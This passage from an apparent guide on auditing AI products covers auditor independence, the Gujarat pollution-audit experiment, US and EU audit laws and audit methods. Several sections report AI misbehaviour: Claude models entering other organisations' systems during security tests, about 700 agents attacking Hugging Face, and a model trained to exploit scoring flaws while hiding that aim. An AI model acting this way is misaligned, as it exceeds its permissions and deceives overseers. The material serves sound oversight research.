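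Small companies may object to the extra work. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge in *Evaluation Cards* that forms testers had to fill in by hand have not been widely adopted, and their own system gathers most of its information automatically. Testing software could fill in the versions, settings, dates and counts from its logs, so people would only have to write the lines on funding and expiry. The software can also explain what information is missing to readers without technical knowledge. When the settings are missing, Evaluation Cards displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

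Companies may also worry that they will lose customers if they publish their failures. A pharmacy that publishes eight missed crises could lose business to one that advertises only an A, since many people too readily assume that a company reporting no failures had none. A grader can reduce this disadvantage by requiring the same record for every product it grades.

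## Independent evaluators and laws that require audits

The record for the repaired pharmacy assistant included a line on funding, because nearly every evaluator depends on somebody. The word "independent" doesn't tell readers on whom, so it helps to ask five narrower questions:

1. Who pays the evaluator, and does the amount depend on the result?
2. Who picks the evaluator?
3. Who sets the tests, including the hazards and the pass marks?
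4. Who controls access to the product, the staff and the records?
5. Who decides what to publish?

If the answer to all five questions is "the maker", the work is first-party, however the report is labeled. Most evaluators depend on the maker for something, and one dependence can cancel the benefit of being independent in other ways. For example, a university team might use its own money and tests but sign a contract that lets the maker veto the paper.

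Outsiders can test some AI tools without permission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for California's legislators, Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over black ones. Twitter later confirmed this. The users could test the tool because anyone could upload a photo, but they could not have inspected its training data.

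### Four hard cases

| | Nonprofit partly funded by makers | Auditor hired by the maker | Rival company | Government laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, including some makers | The maker | The rival | Taxpayers |
| Who picks the evaluator | The nonprofit picks itself | The maker | The rival picks itself | The government |
| Who sets the tests | The nonprofit | Often both together | The rival | The government |
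| Who controls access | Nobody, if it uses the public app | The maker | Nobody, if it uses the public app | The maker, unless a law compels access |
| Who decides on publication | The nonprofit | Whoever the contract names | The rival | The government |

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute does well on every question except the first, because some of its money comes from makers it rates. Its published red lines make it harder to rate a donor leniently without anyone noticing. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI, a company it rates, also jointly proposed a Californian ballot measure on chatbots, then dropped it after child-safety groups and others objected, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). In October the institute rated ChatGPT for Teens Unacceptable.

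So the alliance evidently did not buy OpenAI a good rating. But one harsh rating can't rule out subtler effects, such as on which products the institute tests first or whether it calls a harm "unlikely" or "infrequent". It would help to know how much each maker gives. An evaluator can afford to lose a donor who supplies 2 per cent of its budget, but if a donor supplies 40 per cent, people's jobs depend on keeping that donor happy.

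A rival has the opposite bias, towards finding faults. Cohere stood to gain when its researchers criticised Arena's leaderboard, but they described their experiments in enough detail for Arena to dispute them and for readers to judge the dispute. A rival's report of a specific failure is worth taking seriously if other people can reproduce it, but its overall grade is worth much less because it has no reason to look for the product's strengths.

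A government laboratory doesn't need the maker's money, but governments have interests of their own. China's national standard counts harm to the national image as a safety risk. Another government might want to protect a domestic company or might classify the results. A laboratory that tests only by agreement with the maker can also lose its access after a bad report.

Anthropic proposed terms in June 2026 that deal well with the last two questions. According to the committee's analysis of SB 813, evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models. They could publish almost anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. But the developer would still hire the evaluator, so the first two questions remain, and those are the hardest for an auditor hired by the company it audits. A fixed fee removes the reward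 for a particular result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pick and pay auditors comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat had required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured what the plant released into the air and water, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

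Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000.

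The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges turned up unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
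- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the bottom quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the same engineers also visited a sample of the plants still under the old system. Nobody had told the auditors there to expect re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 41 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. The auditors seem to have invented results that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all the pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

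The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found more truthful reporting under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the drop.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants reduced their emissions the most. They risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

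Some misreporting continued under the new system, where 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers' readings. Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Re-checks alone would have little effect, because auditors known for leniency would still win customers unless auditors were randomly assigned to plants. And if no one re-checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

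### Would the same reform work for chatbots?

A regulator could copy the design fairly directly. Companies would pay into a fund, the regulator would choose an auditor at random and pay a fixed fee, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the audits. If an auditor falsified ten reports, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one was re-checked (1 − 0.8^10).

A software audit is easier to re-check than a factory audit in one respect, because no engineer has to travel to the site and sample a chimney. A second tester can open an ordinary account, send the same prompts and mark the first team's transcripts again. Using accounts that the company can't identify also guards against it changing its behavior for the audit. In Gujarat, plants knew the date of each audit and could switch on their filters for the day.

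Chatbot safety is harder to measure than pollution was in Gujarat, however. The engineers there used the same methods as the auditors, and the limit for particles was a number, 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Deciding whether a chatbot answered a distressed teenager well enough takes judgement, so two honest teams can disagree. Their results can also differ by chance. If an auditor reports two missed crises in 100 and the second team finds five, luck could easily explain the gap, but it could hardly explain a gap between zero and 12. Re-checks of this size would therefore catch an auditor who made results up, though probably not one who was slightly too lenient. The bonus for agreement could also give auditors a reason to prefer tests on which everyone agrees, such as requests for bomb recipes.

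A chatbot may also change in the ten days between the audit and the re-check, so the company would have to keep the audited version running.

Gujarat had two other advantages. It had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more firms wanted to join than the researchers could use. Its regulator was also willing to shut plants down. If nobody acts on a bad audit of a chatbot, its developer has less reason to fix it than a Gujarat dye plant has to clean its wastewater.

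Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Still, AI auditors have no obvious immunity to the temptation to please a client. Gujarat's auditors held the right degrees and risked losing their certificates, yet the same audit firms reported differently depending on who had picked and paid them.

### New York City's hiring law

An audit law can also fail because hardly anyone publishes an audit. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers who use certain automated tools to screen job applicants. They must have an outsider audit the tool for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

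In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. A missing audit could mean that the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. Applicants can't tell which of these is true, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

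The usual measure in these audits divides the rate at which a hiring tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most. Lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above that level. Perhaps most hiring tools are fair, but employers with bad results could also easily avoid posting them.

New York City did little to check whether companies complied with the law. New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

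Rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part in the decision, so two complaints are not evidence that the law worked. Parents are no more likely to notice that a company has skipped an audit of its chatbot. An audit law therefore needs either a public list of the products it covers or a rule that companies that consider themselves exempt must say so and explain why.

### California's audits of companion chatbots

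In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed three California laws on AI audits. Of these, only SB 1119 requires companies to have their products audited. Its short title is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager whose death in 2025 the bill's authors blame on ChatGPT. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

The law covers companion chatbots, defined as those that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. The definition excludes customer-service bots, so the pharmacy assistant would be exempt even though it missed 12 crises in 100. A homework chatbot might or might not be covered.

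GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. Most of the safety duties, including a crisis protocol, parental controls and a two-hour daily limit for children that a parent can change, start on 1 July 2027. A company that lets children use its chatbot must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if that is later, and every two years after that. It must also have an audit before any major change that its own risk assessment shows will increase the danger to children. Companies with yearly revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032.

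The auditor reports on whether the company has set up and followed the policies the law requires. The report must describe the testing behind the company's safeguards, but the law doesn't require the auditor to test the chatbot. The law guarantees the auditor access to documents, though the company may insist on showing them only at its own premises and limit note-taking.

The secrecy rules are tighter than the word "audit" might suggest:

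- The company keeps the full report and sends the state's Attorney General a summary within 30 business days.
- It posts a "high-level summary" on its website within 90 days.
- The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", after the company has made reasonable redactions, and must then keep it confidential.

The company is responsible for both summaries. One of its officers must attest that the Attorney General's version is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury.

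The final text of the bill omits the stronger audit provisions of an earlier draft. According to the committee's analysis of 1 July, that draft required yearly audits under rules written by the Attorney General, who would have received every report and published an annual overview. Researchers could have applied to study anonymised data from the audits.

The printed law also contains two versions of the audit section, and only one can take effect. The first forbids any fee that depends on the audit's result and requires the lead auditor to certify the findings under penalty of perjury. The second contains neither rule and applies if AB 1405, the law on registering auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Newsom had signed AB 1405 the day before. The official digest that CalMatters (2026) reproduces still mentions the perjury rule, so a reader who reads only the digest will overestimate the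 audits' legal force.

### The register and the voluntary framework

AB 1405 is meant to supply the independence rules that the second version leaves out. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering. Registered auditors must follow these rules, among others:

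- They can't have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one.
- They can't audit their own work.
- They can't assign someone who worked for the company on the same subject in the past 12 months.
- Nobody working on an audit may look for a job with the company until it is over.
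- The report must list what the auditor could not assess and any gaps in access.

The last rule is probably the most useful to a reader, provided the company's summary includes that information. The rule on jobs is weak because the final version would let an auditor start working for the company the day after the audit, whereas an earlier draft barred this for 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of these rules.

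The first chatbot audits are due by 1 January 2029, the same day that auditor registration becomes compulsory. A company that finishes its first audit in 2028 could therefore hire an unregistered auditor, who would not be bound by AB 1405's rules. SB 1119 would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but the version that applies doesn't define independence.

Registration also doesn't prove that an auditor is skilled. Auditors describe their own services and methods, and the state must print a notice that it isn't endorsing them. The third law, SB 813, goes further by creating "independent verification organizations", which the state will designate for their expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), officials have until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The company being assessed may pay these organisations market rates, but the payment can't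 depend on the result.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary, so no company has to use an independent evaluator. A company may still want an audit, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm must treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive.

The June version of the bill would also have created a state commission to write two sets of safety standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for better practice. Legislators removed the commission and the standards on 24 August. The software industry group BSA welcomed the change but still called a state framework premature. Removing the standards matters because auditors need criteria to audit against. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that safety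 audits work best with a defined set of expectations.

### Illinois and the largest developers

Illinois passed its law first, on 6 July 2026, but the law requires audits of companies rather than applications. It covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon and contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. It would not cover a chatbot that mishandled one child's crisis.

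From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an outside auditor every year. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's rules on its safety framework, a public document that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risks. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

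Illinois requires more public disclosure than California. The developer must publish the audit report itself, along with a summary, within 30 days. The developer makes the redactions and must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The state receives the same redacted copy as the public, and DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full version.

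| | Gujarat experiment | California, companion chatbots | Illinois, large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A central fund, at a flat rate | The company | The developer |
| Who picks the auditor | A lottery | The company | The developer |
| What the auditor checks | Measured pollution | Policies and controls, with evidence of testing | Compliance with the safety framework rules |
| Who sees the full report | The plant and the regulator | The company; the Attorney General for cause, after redactions | The developer |
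| What the public sees | – | A high-level summary | A redacted report and a summary |

Both American laws leave the company to choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat did before the experiment. Their independence rules are closer to Gujarat's old safeguards than to its reform.

### Where the EU accepts the maker's own assessment

The European Union's AI Act often does not require an outside assessor. Providers of "high-risk" systems must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting the system on the market. Under Article 43, providers must do this assessment themselves for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including marking students' work, sorting job applications and scoring people's credit. The provider then signs a declaration, which ISO/IEC classes as first-party work.

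Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems, such as face recognition, and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Providers of biometric systems can do their own assessment instead, but only if they have fully applied the official technical standards.

Many ordinary chatbots aren't high-risk under the EU AI Act, so they need no conformity assessment. A provider whose product falls under a listed use can sometimes conclude that it poses no significant risk, record its reasons and skip the assessment. New York's employers had similar discretion. EU authorities can demand the records and challenge the conclusion, but this helps only if they review the records.

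An authority could make these self-assessments more convincing by repeating a random share of them, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Business groups object first to the cost. The American Innovators Network told California's legislators that SB 1119 would burden start-ups disproportionately. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032, though the objection would be a good argument against auditing every start-up. Until then, even a $1 million audit would cost the smallest company covered 0.2 per cent of one year's revenue. The exemption has a drawback, since a small firm's careless product can hurt a child as badly as a large firm's. A cheap outside test for a few severe hazards would suit small firms better than either a full audit or no test at all.

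Officials also expected an earlier version of AB 1405 to cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That is a lot for a register that doesn't test anyone's competence. Spending part of that money on re-checks might do more good.

A shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious problem. Auditing a companion chatbot requires expertise in language models, child psychology and evidence, and few firms have all three. If demand for audits grows before there are enough qualified auditors, companies will hire whoever is available. California's accountants could fill some of the gap because they know how to examine a company's internal controls. But most of them have never judged whether a reply to a suicidal 14-year-old was adequate, so they would need to work with clinicians. A small pool of auditors also makes assigning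 them by lottery less effective, though choosing one of three firms at random still prevents a company from picking the most lenient.

The shortage of auditors is a reason to phase in required audits, starting with the most widely used products. The shortage does less to justify waiting for more auditors, because few firms will train them if no one is required to buy audits.

The next complaint is that audits become box-ticking, and California's law allows this. A companion chatbot's maker could have a crisis protocol, a responsible executive and a file of test results, and receive a clean audit, even if the chatbot missed one crisis in eight. The auditor would have checked that the protocol existed and that staff followed it. The obvious fix is to make the auditor also run some tests on the live app and report the failures for each severe hazard. Paperwork checks are still useful, since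 only someone inside the company can find out whether staff deleted bad results or ignored a warning.

Bad audits can also do harm by giving false comfort. Gujarat's regulator knew that the old reports were unreliable and mostly ignored them, but parents have no such inside knowledge. Many will take "independently audited" on a download page to mean that somebody tried the chatbot and found it safe. The high-level summary that California requires could correct this impression or reinforce it, because the law doesn't specify how much detail to include. The Attorney General could publish a sample summary that covers whether the auditor tested the chatbot at all, how many crises the chatbot missed, and who chose the auditor.

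## How an audit is carried out

A full audit goes further than California's law requires and combines paperwork with tests. Suppose the insurer of the invented pharmacy wants an audit of version 2.5 of its assistant. The auditor would work in this order:

1. Fix the claims and the standard.
2. Identify the exact version.
3. Agree access.
4. Write the test plan.
5. Run and repeat the tests.
6. Check the judge against people.
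7. Let the maker correct facts.
8. Write the report.
9. State when it expires.

### The claims and the version

An auditor needs a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "The assistant gives a helpline or emergency number to at least 95 per cent of customers who clearly disclose a crisis", rather than "The assistant is safe". Dividing a safety case into separate claims also lets a reviewer accept one and reject another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case about misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) into eight numbered claims, though it covers the company's models rather than an application.

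Some claims should be about working practices, such as whether staff rerun the crisis tests before every update. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, note that few evaluation tools cover both how people build a system and what it does in use. The auditor must also be free to add claims and to reject the maker's pass marks. Without a fixed list of claims, a maker whose assistant scored 88 per cent could say afterwards that it had promised only to help "most" people in a crisis.

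Next, the auditor records the version of the model, the standing instructions, the filter settings, the tools and the documents the assistant can search. Without this record, nobody can say later which product the grade applies to. The model's version needs particular care because many firms rent their model from a supplier and ask for "the latest" version, which can change during an audit.

If the tests use a separate copy of the assistant, the auditor should check that it matches the live one. One way is to send 200 harmless prompts to each. If the copy refuses 20 and the live assistant refuses 36, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50, so the auditor should find out what differs before going on.

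### Agreeing access

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that an access agreement specify what the evaluator may see, how to handle confidential information, how to protect the evaluator's independence, and what legal protection the evaluator has. The pharmacy's auditor would need ordinary customer accounts, the standing instructions, the filter settings and the logs of earlier tests. Nobody can foresee every request, so the agreement should also set a deadline for the maker to answer new ones.

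An auditor who starts without an agreement on access may learn in the last week of the audit that they can't see the logs. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The auditor also has to ask how the company gathered its records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. It had found them with an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed transcripts containing a fourth incident, which were found in August while the company was assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million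 transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has tried to standardise the terms of such work. Transluce's launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*, announced a new standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. METR's recent work on Anthropic shows that an evaluation can do well on one of these conditions and badly on another.

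*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied on a single internal document. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. METR's second publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), used extensive internal data. This time Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when a removal affected its findings. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated reason was that the details could help rival developers.

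Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, with no company veto over their risk analysis, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese online paper Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Greater access gave METR better evidence, but readers could check less of it. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

### Checking the maker's tests or running different ones

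The test plan has to divide the auditor's time between what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmatory and robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, the auditor checks the tests that the maker has already done. In a robustness assessment, the auditor tests the product with methods they chose themselves.

Suppose the pharmacy assistant's maker reports that it handled 98 per cent of crises, but its marking program passes any reply that contains a phone number, even the shop's own. The Forum describes three confirmatory methods, and they would have different chances of catching this:

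- Replication means running the maker's tests again. With the same prompts and the same marking program, the auditor would get about 98 per cent too.
- A methodology review examines whether the tests measure what they are supposed to. A careful reviewer would see the marking rule and object. But this method misses mistakes that appear only when the tests run, such as a login fault.
- A holistic review follows the argument from the results to the conclusion that the product is safe. It can catch a leap of logic, but it relies on documents, which describe how a system should work and not always how it does.

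A robustness assessment would probably catch the fault even if no one read the rule. The auditor might ask clinicians to write 100 new disclosures and mark the replies themselves. The clinicians would soon notice that customers in distress were being sent to the shop's order line.

New tests can't replace the confirmatory work, though, because they don't check the maker's records. Replication also helps explain any difference between the auditor's figure and the maker's. For the pharmacy, a sensible plan would be to rerun a random sample of the maker's tests, concentrate on results close to a pass mark, and spend most of the remaining time on new tests of the severe hazards.

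The auditor must write the plan, including the number of tests, before seeing any results. Suppose the assistant's true pass rate on crises is 92 per cent and the pass mark is 95 per cent. If the auditor runs all 400 planned tests, the assistant has less than a 2 per cent chance of reaching the mark by luck. If the auditor starts checking the results after 20 tests and stops as soon as the score reaches 95 per cent, the chance is already 52 per cent at the first check.

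The plan should let the auditor add tests when a tester notices something unexpected, such as the assistant giving odd advice about children's doses. The report must then give the date and reason for each added test and keep its results separate from those of the planned tests.

### Running the tests and checking the marks

The auditor should send each prompt more than once, from accounts that the maker can't recognise. The auditor should also send the prompts in random order over several days, so that a brief fault at the model's supplier doesn't spoil all the crisis tests. The auditor keeps every transcript, including those from runs that went wrong.

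People then mark a sample of the replies without seeing what the marking program decided, because someone who knows the program passed a reply is more likely to pass it too. If two clinicians disagree with each other on many replies, the standard is probably too vague, and the auditor needs to rewrite it and have all the replies marked again.

An automated judge can also fail by omitting evidence. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes an investigation by Greenblatt and colleagues, from Redwood Research and METR, into a hacking incident in which about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The investigators used other AI agents to help analyse roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. Those agents repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and were overconfident. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, and more careful marking could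 not have made up for the missing data.

### Corrections and the report

Before publishing, the auditor shows the maker a draft and gives it a fixed time, such as ten working days, to point out factual errors. For example, the auditor may have tested the application with its leaflet reader turned off. If the auditor skips this step, one such mistake could discredit an otherwise correct report.

The maker may try to use the same step to soften the conclusions. METR has dealt with this by publishing what changed. When Anthropic revised a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions, with an appendix on the differences between the two reviews. The pharmacy's auditor could similarly publish the maker's objections and what it did about each.

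The maker may also repair a fault as soon as it reads the draft. That is good for customers, but the report should still describe the original failure, then give the result of a new test on the repaired version. Giving only the second result would hide how the product behaved when the audit began.

The finished report addresses each claim in turn. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to explain why they made a test, which risks or benefits it examines and which contexts the results apply to. Without this, a hospital might assume that an audit of a pharmacy's AI shop assistant also covers advice to hospital patients. The report should also judge separately whether each claim is probably true and whether the maker's evidence is good enough to establish it.

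### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the evidence

The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues shows why these verdicts can differ. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause such harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

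Five months earlier, METR had similarly accepted a conclusion but criticized the evidence for it. Anthropic had argued in its February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

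An auditor can also accept a report's main conclusion and dispute a narrower one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These reviews concern a company's most advanced models, but the distinction matters just as much for ordinary applications. Suppose the pharmacy says the risk from planted instructions is low because it has a good filter. The auditor agrees that the risk is low, but only because the pharmacy has turned off the leaflet reader, so the assistant reads no outside documents. If the auditor reported only "low risk", the pharmacy could turn the reader back on and rely on a filter that nobody had shown to work.

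### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, which differ in what the auditor sees and what he or she takes on trust. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements about itself | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 |
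| 2, moderate | Also samples of training and test logs, past incidents, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Months, $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Also the inner workings of every model, all training data and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Years, several million dollars a year |
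| 4, very high | Also tamper-evident records, the computing hardware and surprise inspections | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied encryption | Continuous, several million dollars a year |

Level 1 can catch glaring problems, such as a safeguard that plainly doesn't work, but it can't show whether staff follow the documents they hand over. A company's statements can still be useful. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR before releasing GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. That confidence would have been misplaced if the answers had been false.

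At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the audited model is the one customers get. These checks can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not careful fraud.

When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible. To rule out a hidden model at level 3, the auditor has to account for how the company used its computing power, and reliable methods for this don't exist yet. The auditor also needs to test models without exposing either side's secrets, and the tools for this had run only on small systems outside normal use. Level 4 adds checks for tampering with the hardware. Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

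Levels 3 and 4 pose organizational obstacles as well as technical ones. At level 3, someone other than the company must pay the auditor, and at level 4, several teams that share no tools or staff must check the same facts.

The levels were designed for companies, so they need some adapting for a single application. Level 1 needs the least because it already concerns one system. For the pharmacy, it would mean a few weeks of testing with the filters on and off, plus a review of the maker's documents. Level 2 would add the logs, the staff interviews and the check that the tested version is the live one. The cost should be well below the figures in the table, which are for audits of companies that build the most advanced models.

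The highest levels are easier for an application in some ways and harder in others. The pharmacy trains no models, so its auditor doesn't have to look for hidden ones, and could read every log and change record as it appears. But a pharmacy that rents its model can't show anyone the model's inner workings or training data. The auditor has to rely on the supplier's statements about those, and the report should name the supplier and list the statements the auditor relied on.

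### How good auditors are at finding flaws

An audit that finds no problems is weak evidence of safety if the auditor would have missed them anyway. The best way to test this is to plant a flaw and see which auditors find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit mistakes in the program that scored its answers during training. For example, the program gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its inner workings and training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find it.

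Anthropic later gave AI agents a version of the same task. A single agent found the cause in 13 per cent of runs, and pooling findings from many runs raised this to 42 per cent, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

The human result supports giving auditors deep access, but it comes from a single flaw in a single model. The fourth team also had different people, so access may not fully explain its failure. All the teams knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a real product doesn't know this and may give up sooner or report a harmless quirk as a serious fault. The hidden aim was also a fault in the model itself, but products can also fail for other reasons. If a pharmacy assistant misses crises because someone entered the wrong filter setting, an auditor can see the failure from outside, and reading the settings would help more than studying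 the model.

A body that approves auditors could run such trials on applications. It would make ten copies of a shop's AI assistant, each with a different flaw, and a few copies with none. An auditor who found seven of the ten flaws would have an estimated success rate of 70 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 89 per cent. The body would use the clean copies to measure how often the auditor raises false alarms. All the copies must stay off the shop's public website.

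Two teams can also estimate what they have both missed without planting anything. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in the pharmacy assistant, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so if it found half of all the flaws, there are about 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 flaws, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The estimate is too low if some flaws are much easier to spot than others, because both teams will then find the easy ones. Even so, the estimate is a better guide than one team's confidence in its own work.

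### When the grade expires

An audit describes a product at one point in time. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that "A system that passed evaluation last month may behave differently today." Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them stop being true. If a report gives no expiry conditions, the maker can keep displaying the grade long after replacing the audited product.

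For the pharmacy assistant, a reasonable set of rules would be:

| Change | What happens to the grade |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same one | The whole grade lapses |
| An edit to the standing instructions | The whole grade lapses unless a short retest of every severe hazard gives matching results |
| A change to a filter | Results lapse for the hazards it screens and for false refusals |
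| A new tool or source of documents | Results lapse for data leaks, planted instructions and other attacks |
| Voice, a new language or a new age group | The grade stands but doesn't cover the new use |
| A new colour scheme | Nothing |

The rule for edits to the standing instructions is strict because even small edits can make a model less safe. Without the retest, the pharmacy could lose its grade over a change to its opening hours. The auditor has to write these rules into the report, because a maker who is left to decide which changes are minor will classify most of them that way.

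A grade also needs to expire after a set period, such as six months, even if the product hasn't changed, because attackers learn new tricks and customers start to use the assistant in ways the auditor never tested.

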